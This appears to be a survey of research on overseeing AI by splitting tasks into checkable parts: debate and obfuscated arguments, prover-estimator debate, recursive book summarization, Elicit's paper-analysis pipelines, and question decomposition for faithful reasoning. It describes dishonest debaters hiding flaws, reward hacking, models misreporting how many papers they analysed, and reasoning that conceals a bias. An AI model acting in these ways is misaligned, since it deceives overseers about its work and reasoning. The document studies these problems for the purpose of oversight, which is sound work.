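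A judge who was right about each step 95% of the time would do little better, because they would reject about five steps of a sound 100-step argument by mistake and about six steps of the flawed one. If the judge rejected an argument at the first doubtful step, they would reject nearly every honest argument of that length. The physics debates had the same difficulty. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly expanded, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

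If people could judge the smallest steps almost without error, checking every step would work, but then the debaters could write out the whole argument and no debate would be needed. Writing it all out is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that even when a model's computation is short, the version a person could judge may be far too long to produce. If only one of 100 steps is flawed, checking $k$ of them at random finds the flaw only $k$% of the time.

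Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments small enough for them to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are false. They expected the same limit to apply to iterated amplification, where a model might break a question into sub-questions that it cannot answer. This problem differs from the build-up of random errors over a long chain because a dishonest debater can put the flaw where it is hardest to find. It is unclear how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments with hidden flaws for every physics question they studied, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws.

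### What experts know but cannot lay out

The physics debates are also relevant to Stuhlmüller's textbook problem. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a physicist who has worked on many problems may avoid an approach because it feels likely to get messy. The feeling may be reliable, but it does not rest on a chain of reasons that the physicist could give a judge. They therefore thought debate was better suited to knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge gained by finding patterns in many examples.

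These experiments make it doubtful that people can divide up a problem when solving it takes insight that depends on long immersion. The relay players could not get immersed in ten minutes, and the debaters could not pass on what they had learned from being immersed. Neither experiment shows that dividing such problems is impossible, and Ought always expected to need far more contributors and better tools than it had in 2018.

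Language models partly avoid the problem because every call draws on what the model learned in training, which in effect includes the textbook. A call should therefore be much more useful than a programmer with ten minutes and an unfamiliar document. But no overseer could follow that learning as it happened. A pipeline that relies on insight from training has not split that insight into checkable pieces, and its overseers may face the same difficulty as a lay judge listening to the physicist.

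### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offered a theoretical reply to obfuscated arguments. They no longer require the honest opponent to find the flaw. The debate goes roughly as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few sub-claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for which sub-claims are true, including how they depend on each other.
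3. The prover picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high.
4. They break down that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

For each challenge, the prover receives a reward proportional to

$$a\,(v - \hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability for the claim, and $a$ is $+1$ if the prover called it too low and $-1$ if the prover called it too high. In the last round, the human judge sets $v$ to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In earlier rounds, $v$ is 1 if the claim follows from a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities and 0 if it doesn't, so the estimator loses by being inconsistent. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains from a challenge.

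With the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that it could equally well be any of them. That makes each step 99% likely to be true. If the prover picks a step and calls 99% too low, the prover gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true, and loses 0.99 in the other case:

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Calling it too high also earns nothing on average. The prover cannot profit from a flaw that neither side can find, and the estimator only has to describe their shared uncertainty accurately. (In practice each round would use only a few sub-claims, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with their number. The debaters would reach 100 steps through several rounds.)

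But a dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a true argument. If all 100 steps are true, it can still claim that exactly one is false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. It then rejects the conclusion completely, yet its probability for any step the prover checks is off by only one percentage point. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are related. A chain in which all 100 steps must hold has $\rho = 100$. In their example of a stable argument, the majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two-thirds of the studies support it. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so $\rho =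 4$.

With $d$ levels of decomposition, an honest prover's expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$, but one in 100 million for $\rho = 100$, which is far too little to train on. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not need stability, because a prover with a false answer gains little on average even from an unstable argument. But an honest prover who has only unstable arguments may also lose. The method is therefore safe but rejects some true answers, and Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling delicate honest arguments from obfuscated ones remains unsolved. A long mathematical proof is a typical delicate argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could verify mathematical sub-claims, leaving debate for those that rest on plenty of noisy evidence.

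Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. But their proof builds this estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody has, so it does not show that ordinary training would find one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and assumes the final human judgments are correct. A version of the paper dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. They report no experiments with models, and they don't know how many important questions have stable arguments.

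### Sub-tasks that still need judgment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines whether decomposition would help to oversee AI systems that do alignment research. That research would ultimately produce an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system secretly pursues a goal of its own. Such an estimate is hard to check because there are no clear criteria for a good one, people's judgments about it are systematically flawed, and nobody can safely deploy the system to find out.

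Some of the sub-tasks would be hard to judge too. For example, one sub-task might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the system that developers want to release. Experts could disagree about this, but current proposals for debate and amplification assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each sub-task. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful as long as the sub-tasks are easier to judge correctly than the original task. Whether this is true for alignment research is an open question.

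Combining the answers may be harder still. Suppose ten studies find nothing wrong with a system, and a dangerous system would have had a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a dangerous system would pass all ten about once in a thousand times. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and any system would pass if it is wrong, then a dangerous system has about a 10% chance of passing all ten. Each study can be correct within its scope, and a reviewer who checks them one by one may never notice the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods do not handle such dependencies well. The estimator in a prover-estimator debate can at least express how the sub-claims depend on each other, but the method still needs a rule for combining the answers.

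These are arguments rather than experimental results, and Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to test them. In one, non-experts would use a decomposition method on tasks that they find hard to judge but experts can grade. In another, AI systems would make predictions about sets of related events, to check whether the systems can combine connected pieces of evidence correctly.

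## Summarizing whole books by summarizing their parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used novel summarization to test whether people can supervise a task by judging its parts when judging the whole is too much work. Labelers who had not read the books trained a language model to summarize them. People who had read a set of newer books then graded its summaries of them. The models were versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A novel often has more than 100,000, too many for a single call. These models are out of date, but the experiment shows what happens when people train every level of a decomposition and nobody checks the result against the original.

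### From passages to a book

A simple program cut the book into passages, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible, and the model summarized each passage. The program then joined the summaries into groups for the model to summarize, and repeated this until one summary remained.

| Level | Calls for a typical book | What each call receives | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
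| First merge | about 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Second merge | about 3 | up to 8 first-merge summaries | 384 tokens |
| Final merge | 1 | the second-merge summaries | 384 tokens |

Each call also included as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit, to give the model some context from earlier in the story. The same model did every task, since each one was to summarize a piece of text. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to choose how to divide the text. Later designs such as *Recursive Language Models* (2025) let a model call itself on parts of its input.

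### Judging a summary without reading the book

Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning.

At both stages, labelers worked on one call at a time. They needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, then four minutes to write a summary or a minute and a half to compare two. For a merge, they read the summaries the model had received and judged how well the new summary reflected them. By contrast, a labeler needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 of the small judgments, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

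Each call was a separate training episode with its own score, so the model could not earn reward for a passage summary by making the final summary more exciting. This rules out the incentive that would corrupt the screening step in the iron review. The levels still affected each other because they shared one model. The best large model trained on all levels did worse at the lower levels and better at the higher ones than a model trained only on the opening of each book.

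Labelers scored each summary separately and compared it only with its direct input, so a mistake copied from a lower-level summary counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something looked contradictory. They chose the simpler method because the model couldn't take in much text at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and the labelers' work.

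Wu and colleagues also had to watch for problems with the reward model. Labelers had to judge each summary relative to its length, since otherwise the model might have learned to write the longest summary allowed. At one point the model began to favor summaries that opened with a statement that some character "reflects," so the researchers started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained by imitation instead of continuing from the last round.

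### What readers of the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, too late for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a score of 6 as similar to the average human summary. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

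The models had either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation for the larger model and helped the smaller one less, but the models trained with reinforcement learning had also learned from much more data. A fairer comparison used the 6-billion-parameter model on passages from the beginnings of books. With 10,000 labels, training on half written summaries and half comparisons did about as well as training on written summaries alone. With 20,000 labels, the mixture was significantly better. Comparisons also took labelers only about a third as long as writing summaries, so they may reduce the time people need to supervise each step.

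Training on only the first merge and the passages below it, perhaps the first 6% of a book, worked about as well as training on the whole tree. This lowers the cost of training, but it also means that including the higher merges brought no measurable gain. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason they gave was that the summaries reaching the higher levels were too poor to learn from. Labelers agreed less often when those summaries were incoherent, so supervision was weakest at the top, where a single call covered the whole book.

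### Following a detail up the tree

Suppose that in passage 20 of a mystery, a guest says he has never visited the house before, then walks straight to the library. In passage 190, the detective accuses him. The model has at most 128 tokens to summarize passage 20, perhaps five sentences, and most of the passage may describe a quarrel at dinner. If the summary does mention the walk to the library, the model must then decide whether to keep it when merging summaries of about a dozen passages into 192 tokens, with nothing so far to suggest that it matters.

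By passage 190, the call has room for only about ten of the preceding summaries, so the summary of passage 20 is left out. If the detective retells the clue, the summary of that passage can include it. If the author leaves readers to make the connection, the clue and the accusation can appear together only near the top of the tree, and only if the clue survives three rounds of compression. The final summary has fewer than two tokens for each original passage.

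A mistake in a passage's summary can be more likely than a clue to reach the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler who saw only the same passage might not have noticed the error. A good merged summary would probably leave out a dance but include a proposal, so the mistake makes the event more likely to reach the final summary. Wu and colleagues found that ratings for whole books were lower than for any single level, as one would expect if errors build up.

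Labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Many summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model also gave too much space to the early parts of books and handled flashbacks badly.

The model sometimes added facts that were in neither the passage nor the earlier summaries. When Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort, even though they had renamed him too. This is a practical case of the problem with masking the word "iron", because the model recognized the story anyway. The test on new books matters because a summary of a famous book may be accurate partly because the model remembers the book.

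A theme can disappear from a summary even when no step in the tree contains an error that a careful checker could find, such as a confused character or a false proposal. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that suggest growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. In a novel, a man might make one slightly cold remark to his brother in each of 40 passages. A summarizer with room for five sentences is right to leave out each remark, and a labeler who judges each passage alone is right to approve. After all 40 omissions, the summary has lost the resentment that drives the novel. Better feedback on the same steps would not restore it, because every step followed its instructions.

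With instructions to note any tension between the brothers, a call would keep the remarks, but whoever wrote those instructions would already have to know what the novel was about. The programmers in the relay experiment, who had ten minutes each, faced much the same difficulty.

### Reading the whole book at once

In 2021, the model could process a whole novel only if it was split into parts. Many models can now take one in a single prompt. *Attention Flows* (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels. It used only models that could accept more than 500,000 tokens, and the longest novel had 488,101. For these models, splitting is useful only if it has some other advantage.

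Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which a split system can fall short of an ideal answer. The share of the ideal score that it keeps is

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{merge}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The first factor, $\rho_{\text{task}}$, is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every call wrote the best notes its length limit allowed and the best available merging step combined them. The second is the share of that score that remains with the actual merging step. The third, $\rho_{\text{model}}$, is the share that still remains when the calls' actual notes replace the best ones. If the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the system keeps about 65% of the ideal score. Losing the cold remarks lowers $\rho_{\text{task}}$ if the notes have no room for them, and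 $\rho_{\text{model}}$ if there is room but the calls leave them out.

A model that reads the whole text at once avoids the losses from splitting, but may get worse as the text gets longer. Xu and colleagues show that if its loss grows faster than linearly with length, while the loss per piece stays bounded, splitting must do better beyond some length. That length depends on the model, and should be greater for better long-context models.

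They tested this on texts of 128,000 tokens, with models from 2024, and scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.19 when it summarized the text in one pass and 0.28 when it worked in pieces of 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini gained only 0.02 from splitting. In another task, the models had to identify the character whose name was missing from a long script. Llama's accuracy fell from 18% in one pass to 7% with the 8,000-token pieces, since the evidence was scattered across them. Word overlap is a crude measure of a summary, but the contrast between the two tasks fits what one would expect from the novels.

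Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, looked more closely at the facts in summaries of recent novels and US court records, which averaged 133,000 and 156,000 tokens. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, merging agreed better with the facts in an expert's summary than a single pass did, scoring 42 instead of 35 out of 100 for novels and 48 instead of 42 for court records. The comparison somewhat favors merging, because the single pass was limited to 128,000 tokens and so missed part of many documents.

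Merging did not make individual claims more reliable. In a manual check of one novel, 59% of the claims in the merged summary were correct, against 60% in the single-pass summary. The share rose to 73% when each merge also received sentences selected from the book, much as Elicit's pipelines select passages from scientific papers. Wu and colleagues had wanted similar access to the original text. When the selected sentences replaced the summaries, only 49% of claims were correct, and summaries made this way often dwelt on casual dialogue and scenery. One novel is too few to establish the sizes of these differences, but merging seems to require both the summaries and text from the book.

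Models with larger context windows still leave out details. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 legal cases of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included only about 55% of the details on a legal checklist. Most models did worse on longer cases; GPT-5 did not, but its overall score was lower than Gemini's. Extracting the checklist items from the documents piece by piece found, on average, 28 percentage points more of them than the top models' summaries included. That gap overstates the benefit of splitting, because an extractor can list everything it finds, while a summary has to be short.

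Splitting the text therefore still seems to improve accuracy when the task is to collect many separate facts, or when the text is near the limit of what the model can handle. The advantage has probably shrunk for novels that fit comfortably in the prompt, and splitting may well reduce accuracy on themes spread across a book. None of these three comparisons used 2026 models to summarize the same novels both in parts and in a single pass, so the current size of the difference is uncertain.

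The argument that summarizing in parts makes a summary easier to check depends less on how well models read. With a tree of summaries, a person can trace a doubtful claim back to its passage and find the merge where an event was dropped. A summary written in one pass can include citations for its claims, but they won't show what it left out.

Developers can also let a model read everything at once and split only the checking into parts. Dou and colleagues built an agent that searches the case files for 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date or the terms of a settlement, and records each with a quotation from the source. A person can then check a summary against this list without reading the files. The method works for facts that people know to look for, but 78% of the expert summaries also contained facts outside the checklist. A checklist for novels would reveal that a summary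 had left out the resentment between the brothers only if the checklist's designer had included it.

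## Elicit's pipelines for questions about scientific papers

A checklist suits medical papers because reviewers ask much the same questions of every trial, such as what treatments the groups received, whether the control group got a placebo, and how many people dropped out. Elicit, Ought's research assistant, answered such questions with a short pipeline, which Reppert and colleagues set out to improve. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that could handle 4,096 tokens at once, so a long paper did not fit in one prompt. They expected that outcome-based training would eventually far outperform process supervision unless developers had better tools for building pipelines.

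### Finding the step that failed

Iterated decomposition is their name for the following loop:

1. The developer writes a minimal pipeline, perhaps one step that finds the most relevant passage and another that answers from it.
2. They run it on papers for which people have already written the correct answers.
3. They compare the pipeline's answers with the correct ones.
4. For each wrong answer, they look through the record of calls for the step that failed.
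5. They refine that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its prompt, and then run the pipeline again.

Reading the record makes the repair more precise because different errors can produce the same wrong answer. If the pipeline wrongly reports that a trial had no placebo, it may have picked the wrong passage, or picked the right one and misread it, and each error needs a different repair.

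A run can involve thousands of calls, so Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool that records the inputs and outputs of each step and displays them in a browser. A developer can view the calls as a tree or list every call to the same function in a sortable table. Opening a call shows its exact prompt, with the inserted text in a different color from the fixed wording.

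To get the correct answers for the medical studies, two paid workers wrote answers separately, and an Ought worker then settled on a final version, usually after substantial changes. The developers fixed further mistakes as they found them.

### Did this trial use a placebo?

A placebo mimics the real treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants can't tell which group they are in. Comparing a treatment with a placebo usually gives stronger evidence than comparing it with no treatment. The pipeline had to decide whether each trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. Reppert and colleagues chose this task partly because they expected it to be fairly easy.

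In Elicit's existing pipeline, a small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph, and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph or replied that the paragraph did not mention the answer. On the test set, this pipeline classified 34 of 48 trials correctly and gave an acceptable description of 5 of 20 placebos.

All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo. For ten, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and for the other four it mentioned one without fully describing it. In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis, for example, the ranking model picked a passage comparing death rates in the vitamin C and placebo groups. The sentence identifying the placebo as dextrose in water was elsewhere in the paper, so the answering step never received it.

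The developers replaced this with two branches. They modeled one on how they read a paper themselves, starting with the trial arms (the groups that receive different treatments). This branch lists the arms, describes each one, and checks whether any looks like a placebo. It then checks whether participants could tell which arm they were in, and returns "unclear" if they could.

The other branch judges from each paragraph separately whether the trial used a placebo. Plain code then combines these answers, returning yes if at least one is yes and none is no, and returning no otherwise. The whole pipeline returns yes if at least one branch returns yes and the other does not contradict it.

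For descriptions, a new step compared paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, then passed several of them to the answering step.

| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's existing pipeline | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| Final pipeline | 98% | 65% |

The final pipeline misclassified only one trial. Its 65% score for descriptions is less certain, because with 20 trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%.

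When Reppert and colleagues read the traces in ICE, they found that almost all the improvement in classification came from asking the question about every paragraph. The branch modeled on their own reasoning contributed very little. Whenever it tentatively identified a placebo, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell which trial arm they were in, so it returned "unclear."

The developers give a simplified trace for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin. The placebo was the liquid that normally carries the drug, in an identical bottle. When asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, the model answered yes, although identical bottles are meant to prevent this. Anyone reading that step could have spotted the mistake without knowing the correct final answer. But the mistake did not lower the score, because "unclear" did not contradict the other branch, and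 the developers left the trial-arm branch in the final pipeline.

This is a good argument for keeping readable records, since someone who saw only the 98% might have attributed it to the careful reasoning about trial arms. It also shows a weakness in the loop, because developers who look for the causes of wrong final answers have little reason to fix a bad step that doesn't lower the score.

The keyword rule classified a trial as having no placebo if the paper contained words like "open-label," and otherwise as having one if the paper contained words like "placebo." It got 45 of 48 trials right, two fewer than the final pipeline. Both methods searched the whole paper, while the single prompt had to leave out whatever did not fit, so better coverage probably explains most of the pipeline's gain in classification.

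For descriptions, the rule used the first sentence that mentioned a placebo, which was acceptable for only two of the 20 trials. The language model was therefore most useful for combining details from different parts of the paper.

### Adherence, and questions about language research

In another study, the pipeline had to identify the experiments in a paper, the arms of each experiment, and how well the participants in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). The existing pipeline got 53% of 135 adherence answers right, which is a weak baseline. The papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the arms, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%.

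Of the existing pipeline's 64 errors, 51 were false reports that the paper did not mention adherence. In all 51 cases, the ranking model had picked a paragraph that did not mention it. When the developers supplied the right paragraphs, the same answering step scored 77%. They thus learned how much accuracy they could gain by improving the ranking step alone.

For a better way to select paragraphs, they used the answering prompt itself. They measured how likely the model thought it was that the reply to a given paragraph would be "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." If the tokens of that reply are $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the paragraph's score is

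$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, so $s$ is a kind of average probability per token. A low score suggests that the paragraph contains the answer. The pipeline kept every paragraph with a low enough score, and so found 76% of the relevant paragraphs instead of 9%.

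This raised accuracy on adherence to 61%. It reached 70% when the developers added to the answering prompt a few worked examples that showed how much detail an answer should have. The same changes raised accuracy from 40% to 70% for naming experiments and from 55% to 86% for naming arms.

Further decomposition did not always help. One extra step reviewed the selected paragraphs together and discarded those that seemed unnecessary. Another added missing context from earlier in the paper. Adding either one to the improved selection step lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%. The best pipeline only selected paragraphs and answered from them.

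Reppert and colleagues then tried this pipeline on 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions that specialists asked about papers on language processing. They replaced the worked examples with ones from QASPER but did not design new steps. Accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. This suggests that the improvements were not specific to medical trials, though the test left out questions that required tables or figures.

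### Tuning a pipeline to known answers

In all three studies, the developers knew the correct answers. They supervised the steps but judged changes to the pipeline mainly by whether the final answers became more accurate, so in effect they were optimizing the pipeline for outcomes by hand.

This is still much safer than training all the parts together. The developers made few changes, each for a reason they could explain, and nothing in the process pushed a step's output away from its ordinary meaning. The risk of reward hacking was also small, because the correct answers were facts stated in the papers.

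Ordinary overfitting is a more realistic concern. Reppert and colleagues describe their test sets as held out, meaning kept apart from development, and they designed the placebo steps after reading separate papers. But the error counts in their diagnoses match the test scores exactly: 14 errors in 48 trials, 15 in 20, and 64 in 135. They may therefore have used test errors to decide what to fix, which would make the later scores somewhat too favorable. Overfitting probably doesn't explain gains this large, and it is less of a problem for QASPER, where they reused steps developed elsewhere.

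The dependence on known answers matters more for the tasks Ought most wanted to help with, such as long-range forecasting. Without known answers, a developer could still have caught the mistake about the identical bottles, because the step contradicted its own input, but the 51 false reports about adherence would have been much harder to catch. The answering step correctly reported that its paragraph did not mention adherence, and a reader of the trace would have to read the paper to know that a better paragraph existed. Checking what each step did with its input does not reveal what the input left out, as with the themes missing from the book summaries.

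A developer could tune the pipeline on questions that people can answer with effort, then use it on questions that nobody can answer yet. But the mistakes that matter in a thirty-year forecast may never come up in the easier questions. QASPER tests transfer to another field, but its answers were also in the papers.

Automating the loop would blur the distinction between tuning by hand and end-to-end training. Reppert and colleagues hoped that language models would eventually write the decompositions, diagnose errors and revise the programs, perhaps during a run. A model could try thousands of revisions and keep whichever scored best, and that revision might work for reasons nobody intended, even if every step remained in English. They also suggested distillation, training a model to reproduce a pipeline's behavior at lower cost. If a single model call replaced the whole pipeline, there would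 be no intermediate outputs to inspect.

### Elicit after Ought

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which had become a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. An independent board that included Paul Christiano made the decision so that Elicit could raise money and grow. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years.

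Elicit kept Ought's suspicion of training on outcomes. Its essay *Against RL*, published in January 2025, argued that reinforcement learning is at best an intermediate step towards safe superintelligent systems, because it learns little from each example, tends to make reasoning less readable, and encourages reward hacking. The essay called for systems that deliberately work out which beliefs the evidence justifies changing. One possibility was to keep the language model fixed and let the system around it learn. But this was a research direction without a worked-out method, and the essay predicted that reinforcement learning would have many more successes first.

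Elicit's systematic review tool, launched in early 2025, followed a fixed order of searching, screening, extracting data and writing a report. By December 2025, Elicit considered this too restrictive for some research, such as comparing products across regulatory filings, and launched a more flexible research agent.

Elicit's co-founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, explained how its agent works in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A model writes a short program in a language Elicit designed, and software runs the program as written. The program might screen all the papers, then extract data from the ones that remain. The model can therefore adapt the steps to the question, but it can't skip half the papers once the program is running. Byun said document 9,999 gets the same process as document 5.

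Stuhlmüller supported this design with an informal test. He asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had analyzed. By his account, models answered that they had not done what he asked. He attributed this to training on outcomes, because a reader who saw only the finished report would not notice the missing work. This is an anecdote from someone who sells an alternative, but the advantage he claims is easy to understand. Software can guarantee that a model is called on every paper, though not that it reads each paper well.

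Elicit compared models from other companies rather than training its own general-purpose models, and Stuhlmüller said it now used fine-tuning mainly for efficiency. In December 2025, Elicit reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at extracting data and writing reports. Ought had wanted developers to train each part on its own job, but Elicit mostly controls how the parts fit together, while other companies decide how to train them. Stuhlmüller describes all of these models as trained on outcomes.

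The founders had also changed their minds about how to check a process. Byun said they had learned from ICE that checking every step in order is inefficient. She preferred independent checks, such as whether the claims in an answer are consistent and how much the conclusion changes when an input changes. Stuhlmüller still found the record of a model's actions useful. For example, if a model never opened a paper's methods section, he would distrust any claim that depends on the methods, even if he could not see the model's reasoning.

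Elicit continues to measure separate steps. In May 2026, Elicit reported that a single search had found 95% of the studies included in 888 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for its rigorous medical reviews. Its screening step kept 97% of relevant papers when it read only abstracts, and 99.5% when it read full texts. If the losses at these stages are independent, then

$$0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.995 \approx 0.92$$

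so a review that used all three would lose about one relevant study in twelve. Full-text screening also let through 30% of the papers it should have rejected. These are Elicit's own figures, but reporting them by step tells a user where to add human checks. Elicit can measure this kind of accuracy because human reviewers have already decided which studies belong in the reviews.

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an update for investors, describes the company's work more broadly, as turning tasks that are hard to verify into ones that are easy to verify. Its main example is health economics, which includes estimating whether a drug is worth its cost. In this field, it is hard to tell how good an estimate is. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that checking properties such as consistency was fairly tractable, but that reducing something like a company's strategy entirely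 to formally verifiable parts was much harder. He thought partial checks could help find mistakes in an already trained model, but would be much weaker as a training signal because the model would learn to exploit whatever they missed.

In August 2026, Elicit introduced BioDecisionBench, a test that scores both advice on drug development and the reasoning behind it. In Elicit's own measurements, its research agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting. Evaluators can use a test like this before anyone knows how a decision will turn out. But someone must first decide which considerations are important, and an agent could mention all of them and still weigh them badly.

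## Whether answering sub-questions separately makes reasoning more faithful

Readable steps help a reviewer only if they influenced the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into sub-questions increases that influence. The team, nearly all at Anthropic, used a single model that shared its base model with Claude 1.3, so the results come from a generation of models that developers replaced long ago.

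The team wanted to reduce two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In ignored reasoning, the model writes out steps but would have given the same answer without them. In biased reasoning, something in the prompt sways the answer, but the model never mentions it in its steps. For example, Miles Turpin and colleagues had found earlier in 2023 that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them plausibly without mentioning the bias.

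### Three ways to compare two bands

One test question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reads the question and the two choices, reasons step by step in a single call, then picks an answer.

The second method also uses one context, but the model has to write its reasoning as sub-questions and answers. It wrote sub-questions about when The Shins and Paramore formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and chose "yes."

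The third method, factored decomposition, answers the sub-questions in separate contexts:

1. The model reads the original question and lists sub-questions.
2. Each sub-question goes to a fresh call that sees nothing else from the problem. The call that looks up Paramore's date has no idea that anyone wants to compare two bands.
3. The model fills these answers into any sub-questions that depend on them. To find the maiden name of the wife of basketball's record scorer, for instance, it first asks who holds the record, and only then asks who is married to LeBron James.
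4. A last call receives the original question again, along with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses.

### Cutting, corrupting and biasing

Nobody can directly compare a model's actual reasoning with the reasoning it writes, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for signs that the two differed.

They first cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model to answer from what was left. This test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which reasons that if further steps no longer change the answer, the model had probably settled on it before writing them. Let $p(x)$ be the percentage of answers that already match the final one when the model has a fraction $x$ of its reasoning. The score is then roughly

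$$\int_0^1 \bigl(100 - p(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

A model that reached all its final answers without any reasoning would score 0.

In the second test, the same model inserted a mistake into one step, rewrote the steps after it, and answered the question. One question asked whether Kyosuke Himuro and Boy George were both musicians from the 1980s. When the model changed a step to describe Boy George as a Conservative politician, its answer changed from yes to no. The score is the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over three randomly chosen steps for each question.

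The third test added a hint and measured how much it lowered accuracy. If the hint misleads the model but doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read samples and never saw the model mention these hints.

They used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections, 1,200 in all, and averaged the results:

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
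|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change under a biasing hint (percentage points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions tripled the model's sensitivity to inserted errors but did not by itself reduce bias, and hints lowered accuracy more than they did with ordinary chain of thought. Bias fell and sensitivity to truncation clearly rose only when the model answered the sub-questions in separate contexts.

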